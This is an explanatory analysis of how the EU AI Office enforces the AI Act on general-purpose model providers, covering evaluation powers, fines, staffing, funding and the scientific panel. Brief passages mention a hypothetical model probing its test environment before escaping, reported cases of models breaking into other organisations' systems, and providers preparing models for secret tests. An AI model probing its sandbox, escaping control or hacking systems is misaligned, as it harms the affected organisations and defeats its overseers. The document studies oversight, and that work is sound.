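The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself on either of two grounds. The Office may check whether any provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient. For models with systemic risk, it may also investigate the risk directly, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which means it can act without one. It must consult the AI Board of member states in both cases but doesn't need the Board's consent.

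When the AI Office is checking compliance, a company can argue that it already answered the question in its documents. It can't use that argument against an investigation of systemic risk, because the Act doesn't require the AI Office to ask for information first.

The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs (application programming interfaces, the connections through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's procedural rules go much further, allowing access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also specify in its decision how fast the connection must be.

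Testing a model through its public interface can be misleading because its safeguards are on, so testers may learn only that it refuses to help with an attack. Testers who have the weights can retrain a copy until it stops refusing, as someone who stole the weights could, and then measure what it can do.

The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's activity. Otherwise the company could study the test questions and prepare its model for the next round of tests.

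The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, and can find others through an open call or public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and must review the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is sensible, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them.

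A provider may object to an expert in writing, but the objection gives the Commission grounds to end the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The provider can also argue that the access is excessive, because the rules require it to be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose. For instance, it might say that officials don't need the weights to find out whether a chatbot answers questions about nerve agents. That argument would be harder to make if officials wanted to know what the model can still do without its safeguards.

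### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request measures from a provider where necessary and appropriate, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission may tell a provider to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation, copyright and training data, or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may tell the provider to reduce that risk. It may also tell the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

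The provision that lets the Commission order compliance doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider does hardly any adversarial testing of such a model, the Commission can fine it for the breach or try to negotiate commitments. But to order better safeguards under the provision on mitigation, it must first have evaluated the model and found something seriously worrying. The Commission therefore needs testers before it can order safeguards against the dangers that frontier-risk experts care about most.

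The text on withdrawal and recall is oddly looser. It requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, with no evaluation needed. A company would still have good arguments in court against a recall that lacked solid evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Officials who hadn't tested a widely used model would struggle to show that nothing milder than taking it off the market would work.

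The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case. To do so, it must first find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then stop a company from offering a model.

Interim measures are a powerful tool, but they may be legally vulnerable. The Act's articles on models don't mention them, and allow the Commission to use implementing regulations only to set detailed arrangements and safeguards. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently. The Commission's argument seems better where a model is already on the market, but the provider's may be stronger if the Commission tries to stop a launch.

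A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order if the Commission accepts its commitments and makes them binding. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the commitments are ineffective, if the provider breaks them or gave misleading information, or if the systemic risk from that model changes significantly. This only partly addresses the worry that companies will make promises about a model and then replace it, because the provider may still need to make new commitments for each successor.

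### The right to reply and to go to court

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider what legal remedies are available. Before acting, the Commission must give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it may act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

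A company facing a fine has stronger rights. The Commission must send it a provisional account of what it did wrong, called preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to answer. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, though a company can ask for an extension before the deadline.

Once the company has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts that the company hires can normally read the rest of the file without redactions if they accept confidentiality terms.

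The company has no right to see the scientific panel's internal documents and correspondence, so panel members can write frankly to one another and to the AI Office. But if the Commission bases a case on a panel member's test results, it must disclose enough to prove the infringement. The company's specialists will then look for mistakes in the test, so the panel member needs careful records as well as good judgement.

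The provider can appeal against a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The provider can challenge other binding decisions through the ordinary procedure in the EU treaties, where judges decide whether the decision was lawful. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend an order, but a judge can suspend it.

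The Commission may impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it continued. A request for information, or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. A small office can therefore work through cases slowly without running out of time, but a fine imposed five years later would punish a company for a model that is probably obsolete.

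The Commission adopted these procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) says they entered into force on 10 August. That was eight days after the enforcement powers began, too short a gap to have mattered much. The rules form a single regulation that covers both evaluations and fines. A separate implementing regulation, in place since 2025, set up the scientific panel.

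### Different powers over AI systems

In November 2026 the Commission was still working on separate rules for cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, by Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš, broadly supported the draft's rules on access to the file and on time limits for bringing cases. It asked for equal treatment of the parties' deadlines and better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection would make equal sense for start-ups that complain about a model supplier.

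The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office several powers over systems that it lacks over models, as a comparison of the articles in Osborne Clarke's copy shows.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of premises | No express power | Yes, with a judge's approval where national law requires it |
| Daily penalties for continued refusal | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
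| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | No separate ground | Separate ground |
| Usual ceiling for a small company | The higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million | The lower of the two |
| Procedural rules | In force since August 2026 | Draft in November 2026 |

The lack of daily penalties makes it harder for the Commission to deal with a company that stalls. It can threaten a large fine at the end, but it can't charge more for each day the company fails to respond. The article on model fines mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one. The mention looks like a drafting leftover, and the Commission would be unwise to rely on it.

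The difference may be smaller in practice for companies that sell both a model and a chatbot built on it. The AI Office could inspect a company's premises over its chatbot and find documents about the underlying model. The Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. Such an inspection wouldn't help with a model that no product uses yet.

### How large a fine can be

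The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer a request for information, giving misleading answers, denying access for an evaluation or ignoring an order. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

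Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1 percent of turnover or 7.5 million euros, but the official text doesn't support this. Those figures appear in Article 99, where they apply to misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. For model providers a single ceiling covers everything:

Maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

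The fixed sum of 15 million euros sets the maximum fine for providers with a turnover below 500 million euros, the point at which 3 percent of turnover equals 15 million. A developer with a turnover of 20 million euros could therefore be fined up to nine months of revenue, although 3 percent of its turnover would be only 600,000 euros. Article 99 protects small companies by applying the lower figure, but Article 101 has no such rule. The developer would have to rely on the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

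For a provider with annual turnover above 500 million euros, the maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue. Christoph's figure for Alphabet, more than 9 billion euros, corresponds to a turnover of more than 300 billion. The ceilings are higher under the General Data Protection Regulation (4 percent of turnover) and the Digital Services Act (6 percent).

Lawyers could also argue about whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, whereas Article 99 refers to that of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group. If a subsidiary is legally the provider, its parent company would have reason to argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts.

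The ceiling on a fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover rises from 10 billion to 30 billion euros in a year, the ceiling is still 300 million euros, or 1 percent of its new turnover. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice.

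### What the threat of a fine is worth

A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of compliance with the penalty it can expect:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × fine

As an illustration, suppose a company has a turnover of 20 billion euros, so that its maximum fine is 600 million, and it expects to pay about half of that if fined. It can save 40 million by cutting its safety tests short and launching early. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI Office would notice, and a 25 percent chance that the Commission would then fine it. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.25 × 300 million, or 15 million euros, which is less than the 40 million it would save.

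For the tests to make financial sense, the overall chance of a fine would have to exceed 40 million divided by 300 million, or about 13 percent. It is now 5 percent. Doubling either the chance of detection or the fine, which would then reach the legal maximum, raises the expected penalty to 30 million, which is still not enough. Doubling both the chance of detection and the chance of a sanction raises it to 60 million, and the company should then do the tests.

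Capacity therefore affects both the chance of detection and the chance of a sanction, because good testers notice more problems and produce evidence on which the Commission can safely base a fine. Political will mainly affects the chance of a sanction, and can't do much about a problem that nobody has found. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This would raise the chance of detection where a failure could do the most harm, but lower it for all other providers.

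The expected penalty is higher for a company that openly refuses to answer, because the Commission notices a missing reply at once. With a 100 percent chance of detection and the other numbers unchanged, it comes to 0.25 × 300 million, or 75 million euros. A company that gains by testing badly would therefore still lose by refusing to send its test results. It sends them, and the Commission has to find what is wrong with them.

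The formula leaves out some of the consequences companies fear most. A public finding that a company hid a danger could drive away customers and staff, even if the fine were small. An order to withdraw a model could cost more than any fine. If the imaginary company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, six months without sales there would lose it 2 billion euros in revenue, more than three times the maximum fine. The credibility of this threat depends on how willing the Commission is to take the model away from Europeans who use it.

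Delay can help either the Commission or the company. An investigation may hold up a launch, and the company may lose its lead over a competitor. But a fine imposed after years in court may seem minor to managers who needed to launch this spring and who may have left the company before the fine is due.

Fines also have a more basic weakness when the danger is a rare catastrophe. The Act caps a company's fine at 3 percent of turnover, however much damage its model does. A large enough disaster might destroy the company anyway, in which case the threat of a fine would add no deterrence. For such risks, finding a problem and ordering a change before anyone gets hurt is far more useful than imposing a severe penalty afterwards.

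### What would show that the powers are adequate

The best evidence would be a difficult case that the Commission resolves while the model is still in use. For example, it might demand the weights of a leading model, get them on time, find a weakness the company had missed and secure a binding fix. A fine for failing to answer a letter would be weaker evidence, because that breach is the easiest to detect and prove.

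The clearest sign that the powers are too weak would be a serious attempt to use them that failed for legal reasons. The Court might strike down an interim measure because the Act doesn't provide for it, or rule that the powers don't cover a model still in testing. Or the Commission might find that a company had neglected its Article 55 duties but be unable to order better safeguards in time.

If the Commission never uses its powers, outsiders will learn little about whether those powers are adequate. The Act still requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. The Commission must also consider, in a report due a year later, whether the EU needs a separate agency. In both reports it will be judging an enforcement system it runs itself, and there may be no court rulings by then to check its conclusions against.

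## Whether the AI Office has the people, skills and money

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, and about half worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The AI Safety unit, which has to judge whether the most advanced models are dangerous, had 38 staff. A team of that size can probably examine a few models closely each year, but it can't check most of what providers tell it.

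### Counting the staff

The Commission's staffing plans grew quickly at first. *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the Commission wanted about 100 people for the office and would take 20 of them from its other departments. By May it planned for more than 140, who were due to be in place when the office began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

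The office took about two years to reach that size. Voss counted about 85 people in December 2024, of whom about 30 worked on the Act. Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* put the total at 100 in May 2025, with a plan to reach 140 by the end of the year. That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at more than 125, with another 35 due by year's end. Those hires would have brought the total to about 160, which the office still hadn't reached in July 2026.

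Published figures for the AI Safety unit's staff in 2026 range from 36 to "over 40". Virkkunen gave the highest figure in June, and The Next Web gave the lowest on 28 July. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the unit had 38 people. The New York Times put the number at about 40 in September, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. For the two enforcement units together, the official's figures add up to 72, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71.

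These differences are too small to matter. Staff join and leave, and some counts may include temporary staff that others leave out. The best figure to use is 38, because it came from the Commission with a breakdown by unit.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff implementing the Act | AI Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 100 (plan) | – | – | Kroet |
| May 2024 | over 140 (plan) | – | – | Law Society Gazette |
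| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | – | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | – | – | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | – | – | Transformer |
| June 2026 | over 140 | – | over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | – | 36 | The Next Web |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 72 in two units | 38 | Soares |
| Late July 2026 | – | 71 in two units | – | Politis |
| September 2026 | – | – | about 40 | Uuk |

The Commission had proposed 38 new posts for the AI Office, which depended on the EU's budget for 2027, but it hadn't hired 38 extra people. In a widely read report on 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The AI Safety unit coincidentally also had 38 staff, so the two numbers were easy to confuse.

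In November 2025, the European Commission estimated in a budget statement attached to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for new tasks. Fifteen would move from other work in the office, and 38 would be new. The tasks were to supervise AI systems and to run a sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's oversight. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported the same total two weeks earlier. The Commission justified the new posts by the new work, not by a shortage of people to supervise models.

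The Commission advertised about 40 jobs for 2027, mainly in the AI Safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. It didn't say how many each unit would get, but some of the new hires may end up testing models. If the Commission fills all the jobs, the two units will have about 112 people.

In the same budget statement, the Commission said that its existing staff were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision" and already fully occupied. Critics can fairly argue that the second remark undermines the first, since such a team would have nobody to send when a model escapes a lab's control.

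### Why hiring is hard

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, a call for applicants published in July 2026, offers contract posts, not permanent ones. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join in function group IV, the highest grade for contract staff, and paralegals in group III. A specialist who joins in 2027 would therefore have to leave or find another kind of post by 2033, when she would know the providers best and some of them would be glad to hire her.

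Applicants must be EU citizens with a good command of two EU languages. They must also enter a general database of candidates for EU jobs and pass a multiple-choice test. The deadline was 8 September 2026 and the jobs will come up during 2027, so a successful applicant could wait from four months to more than a year. Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

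Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found recent AI Office jobs with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who has worked on the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

Raising salaries would cost the EU little. In its budget statement, the Commission set aside 4.858 million euros for 48 contract staff in 2027, or about 101,000 euros each. Doubling that amount for 40 specialists would add about 4 million euros a year. But András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete with private employers. Objections from other officials would probably be a bigger obstacle to an exception for AI specialists than the cost.

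Nationality further limits whom the Office can hire. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, pointed out that there are few European AI experts and that many of them have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. There is also an unwritten wish to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. The rule that staff must be EU citizens has exceptions, but using them can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after an outcry joined by French President Emmanuel Macron.

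The office has nevertheless attracted some very good people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND who was the safety unit's first member; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Some experts will clearly accept less money for the chance to apply the world's first broad AI law. But they may not stay, and at least two members of the office moved to the British institute in 2025.

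### Two years without a lead scientific adviser

The post of lead scientific adviser, who guides how the office tests and evaluates general-purpose models, stayed empty even longer than the post of head of its safety unit. At first the Commission looked for an adviser among its own staff, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*.

In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel thought this was a mistake. They doubted that the EU institutions already employed a scientist of the right calibre, and feared that a weak appointment would put off other specialists, because good researchers want to work for somebody they can learn from. Britain and the United States had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers for similar bodies within months.

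The Commission advertised the job in November 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had still not chosen anyone a year later. In December 2025 it did fill another post, appointing Matthieu Delescluse head of the AI Safety unit. That post had been vacant since June 2024, and Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

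By late July 2026 the Commission had chosen Alessandro Abate as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He studies how to establish that a system will behave as it should even when chance affects what it does. The office faces a similar problem with AI models, but it's unclear how far his methods will work on models as large as the ones it supervises.

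Because of the delay, the office had no lead scientist while the Code of Practice was being drafted, or for almost a year after the rules for models began to apply. Outside experts such as the Code's chairs filled part of the gap, but they could not interview the people who would test models or decide what the office should learn to test.

### Where the money comes from

The AI Office has no income of its own. The Commission pays for it largely from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technologies such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. When the Commission explained this to the member states in early 2024, it said it wasn't counting on extra money in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked what would get less money as a result.

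There is no published budget for supervising general-purpose models, only a few separate amounts. The broadest is 46.5 million euros for the whole office, a figure Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half the £100 million Britain's institute started with. The office also has contracts worth up to 9.08 million euros for outside technical help. The European Commission estimated that the tasks under the Digital Omnibus would cost about 11.9 million euros over 2026 and 2027 combined, and about 8.2 million a year after that. These sums can't simply be added up, because they cover different periods and may overlap.

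For 2027, the Commission planned to take 6.3 million euros, most of the money for the new staff, from the part of Digital Europe that supports AI projects. Enforcement therefore competes for money with the promotion of European AI within the same programme. The office does both jobs, so when its managers ask for more inspectors, some of their own colleagues stand to lose funding.

The Digital Services Act funds supervision better, by charging the largest online platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such levy on model providers, and the Commission's budget statement lists no new staff paid from fees.

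A levy could pay for a much larger office at a price providers could easily afford. At 101,000 euros each, 200 staff would cost about 20 million euros a year in pay. Split among 12 providers, that is 1.7 million each, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. The formula used to charge platforms would need to change, because a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing under it. A fee based on turnover or training computation would avoid this, but lawmakers would have to amend the Act to introduce one.

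Computing power is the hardest cost to assess, because the Commission hasn't said how much the office has or spends. The office's own capacity may not matter much for models that a company runs on its own servers, since the Commission can demand access to that infrastructure. But the office might have to run models with open weights itself. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no memory for running the model. The office could rent such machines or ask for time on a public supercomputer, but a test that runs a model thousands of times on long tasks would soon become expensive.

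### How much work there is

The staff have to read the safety documents that providers submit, follow up reports of serious incidents, and decide whether a provider's tests were good enough. They also have to evaluate models directly, hold the technical compliance dialogues, answer complaints and whistleblowers' messages, and review the threshold for systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the staff sent their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and they have to read the answers to those as well.

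No public figures show how many incident reports the office has received, how many models it has evaluated, or how many of its staff can run an evaluation themselves. Virkkunen's "majority" with technical backgrounds could mean 21 people or 35. She mentioned cybersecurity in particular, but that expertise is of limited use for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus.

The number of companies is easier to guess. Soares names eight large developers in connection with the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and X. With DeepSeek, Moonshot and perhaps a couple of others, about 12 providers might have models that need close attention. If the office concentrated on the best models, it might have only five providers to watch. A broader count would include the 27 companies that had signed the Code by September 2025, many of which have less advanced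 models.

| Staff | Per provider, if 5 | Per provider, if 12 | Per provider, if 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit in July 2026 (38) | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Both enforcement units in July 2026 (72) | 14.4 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Both units with 40 more people (112) | 22.4 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| Voss's target for both units (200) | 40.0 | 16.7 | 7.4 |

Three people per provider is very few when each provider's model poses several unrelated dangers. The Commission's guidance lists four, from biological attacks to large-scale manipulation. With twelve providers, that makes 48 combinations of provider and danger, and the safety unit has fewer than 48 people.

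Testing every important model for all four dangers would take roughly 79 people working full-time. This assumes that 12 providers each release three such models a year, that testing one model for one danger takes four people six weeks, and that each person works 44 weeks a year. Testing all 36 models would then take 3,456 person-weeks. Testing a quarter of them would take about 20 people.

The assumptions are guesses, and better tools could cut the time a great deal, since AI agents can already do much of the programming for a test. But the result explains why reasonable people disagree so much about staffing. The present unit could test a sample of models if most of its technical staff did little else, but it couldn't test all of them under any plausible assumption about how long a serious test takes.

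### Buying in expertise

The office has tried to make up for its small size by hiring outside specialists. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth 9.08 million euros for technical help with monitoring compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that five of the six contracts deal with particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The last category includes damage to democratic processes, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

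Besides writing reports, the contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how a disaster might happen and which test results should cause alarm. They also build new tests that are "private to the Commission", according to the notice reposted in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*. Keeping the tests secret prevents companies from training their models on the questions, even by accident.

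Some of the contractors are leading specialists. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, heads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) lists itself, SaferAI and GovAI among the other members, and says it has also won a contract to build biological tests for the US government. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

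These contracts give frontier-risk experts a direct way to influence what the regulator looks for, and they are cheap, at about 1.5 million euros on average. But project funding runs out, and the people who understand a test best may leave when it does. A company that dislikes a result may also point out that SaferAI, for instance, has publicly urged the Commission to enforce the Act actively. Such advocacy doesn't make a biological test wrong, but the office will need staff who can defend the test on its merits.

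The AI Office also wants to rely on evaluators that the providers hire. On 15 July 2026 it discussed with experts from 19 organisations how to score such evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says that evaluators should know the danger they are testing for, be skilled at evaluating models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

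Managerial independence is the easiest to check, since it's fairly simple to find out whether an evaluator and a provider share directors. Financial independence is harder to check. A small testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company may soften a bad result without being asked, because it hopes for more work. Workshop participants therefore suggested ways to score financial independence. Operational independence may matter most, because who owns the testing firm makes little difference if the provider chooses the tasks, allows only a week for testing and edits the report.

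A score is more useful here than a pass or fail, because the office could give a lot of weight to a thorough test by an independent firm and little to a hurried one by a firm that depends on the provider, without banning anyone. If its standard for evaluators were too strict, there might be almost no one left to do the work, and if it were too loose, providers could look for a lenient evaluator. The office says its views may still change, so it's too early to tell what it will decide.

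The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission's new powers cover the experts it appoints, but evaluators hired by a provider can still see only what the provider allows.

The office still needs its own specialists to choose the contractors, notice when a test is too easy and decide what to do when two evaluators disagree.

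### Forty people or two hundred

Contractors now build the specialised tools, so the office mainly has to choose which of the providers' claims to check. This strengthens the case for a small team. Only a few companies matter, and the European Commission says most of the relevant ones are putting the Code into practice.

New staff at the AI Office would need managers, and the best evaluators are so scarce that the 150th person hired would probably be much less skilled than the 20th. The UK AI Security Institute's size advantage also looks less overwhelming given that only about 90 of its roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025.

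Those who want 200 staff can argue that a small team is enough only when little is going wrong. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A proper inquiry into either incident could occupy several of the unit's best people for weeks, leaving less time for other providers. A single court case could occupy the lawyers in the same way. Voss also pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 people for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and supervising the most advanced AI models seems unlikely to need far fewer.

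His target covers both enforcement units, so it should be compared with their 72 people, not the 38 in AI Safety. Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027, the two units will have little more than half the staff he wanted them to have by the end of 2025, and they will have more work to do.

Whatever its total staff should be, the office probably most urgently needs more people who can design and run hard tests in biology, cybersecurity or loss of control. The Commission's plan for 2027 may provide some, but it also includes lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the new staff will spend much of their time on the new work on AI systems.

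### What would settle the question

The complaint that 40 people are too few would be much weaker if the AI Office's own staff, rather than a contractor, found a danger in a leading model that the provider had missed. The staff would have to be able to explain how they found it, and the provider would have to be able to reproduce the result.

Smaller successes would count too, such as repeating a provider's test with better tools and getting a much higher score, or sending back a safety report because the testers gave the model too little time. The office could publish such cases without naming the company or revealing the test. It could also publish how many evaluations it completes each year and how quickly it responds to incident reports. Outsiders would learn more from those figures than from another staff total.

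Evidence on the other side would be a serious incident whose warning signs were in documents the office already had. For example, a company's test results might have shown a model repeatedly probing the limits of its test environment months before it escaped. If nobody at the office had had time to read them, the case for more staff would be very strong, but if someone had read them without understanding them, the office would need better specialists first.

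## Whether the scientific panel can make the Commission act

The scientific panel can't order the Commission to act. It has 60 members, more than the AI Safety unit has staff, but they have other jobs. If the panel issues a qualified alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to act, normally within two weeks, but the Office doesn't have to investigate. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert. The panel's clearest contribution by then was to suggest questions for the Commission to put to OpenAI and Anthropic.

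### Who sits on the panel

Under Article 68 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), the Commission selects the experts and sets the panel's working rules in an implementing regulation, which the member states had to approve. They used this power to insist on national quotas, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, who thought the quotas were a mistake, works for Axel Voss, the MEP who wants a much larger AI Office.

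The regulation, which the European Commission adopted in March 2025, caps the panel at 60 members. At least four-fifths of them, or 48 on a full panel, must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these 30 countries gets one to three seats, but the Commission may leave out a country that has no qualified applicant, or if filling that country's seat would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

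Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have somebody ready for the job, and urged the Commission to use those exceptions. He wanted people who had tested general-purpose models while working outside the companies that build them, including some people in their twenties and thirties. He argued that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, who were often close to policy discussions but had little contact with the technology.

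The Commission gave every EU country a seat on the scientific panel. Its membership list has 49 experts from the EU, Norway or Iceland and 11 from elsewhere, where the maximum was 12. Several of those 11 seats went to frontier AI specialists, such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Miles Brundage, an American. The quotas are based on nationality rather than workplace, so Hjalmar Wijk fills one of Sweden's three seats although he has worked for METR, an evaluation group in California.

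The European Commission says applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience. The members' fields include testing what models can do, measuring training computation, cyberattacks and the security of providers' systems. Most members are academics. Judging by their public careers, perhaps 25 of the 60 work mainly on frontier risk, and the others include lawyers, ethicists and roboticists.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, but the Commission makes the appointments under the regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel also includes two other current members of the centre and two former ones, so a twelfth of the panel has links to one research centre. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the November letter that called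 for full enforcement of the rules. Leaders with these backgrounds are unlikely to ignore a serious warning about a frontier model, but their backgrounds also make it easier for a company to dismiss an alert as campaigning.

### Independence from companies and from the Commission

Panel members can't work for AI providers. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

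The hard cases are experts whose organisations work with the companies. Marius Hobbhahn's group, Apollo Research, has tested models for OpenAI before release. The regulation bans certain contracts between an expert and a provider, but has no rule for contracts between a provider and the expert's employer. Zenner, who expected this problem, pointed out that the best people in the field often have a tie to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to attack a model's safeguards. He thought this acceptable if enough other members had none. He is probably right, because a panel without such people would know much less about how companies test their models.

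The regulation has no similar rule about ties to the Commission. In November 2026 the membership list still included Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission had chosen by July as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The list may have been out of date. If he holds both posts, he works for the office that decides what to do with the panel's alerts. Another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the AI Office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither tie is improper, and both men have expertise the panel needs, but an alert criticising the office's work would put them in an awkward position.

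### Ten months without a panel

The Commission appointed the panel ten months after providers' duties began. According to Zenner, hundreds of people applied. The Commission took eight and a half months after applications closed to choose among them.

The delay mattered because the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models until its own enforcement powers began, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. For ten of those twelve months, nobody could issue one. When Anthropic's Mythos showed unusual hacking ability in spring 2026, individual scientists could write to the AI Office but could not start the formal procedure.

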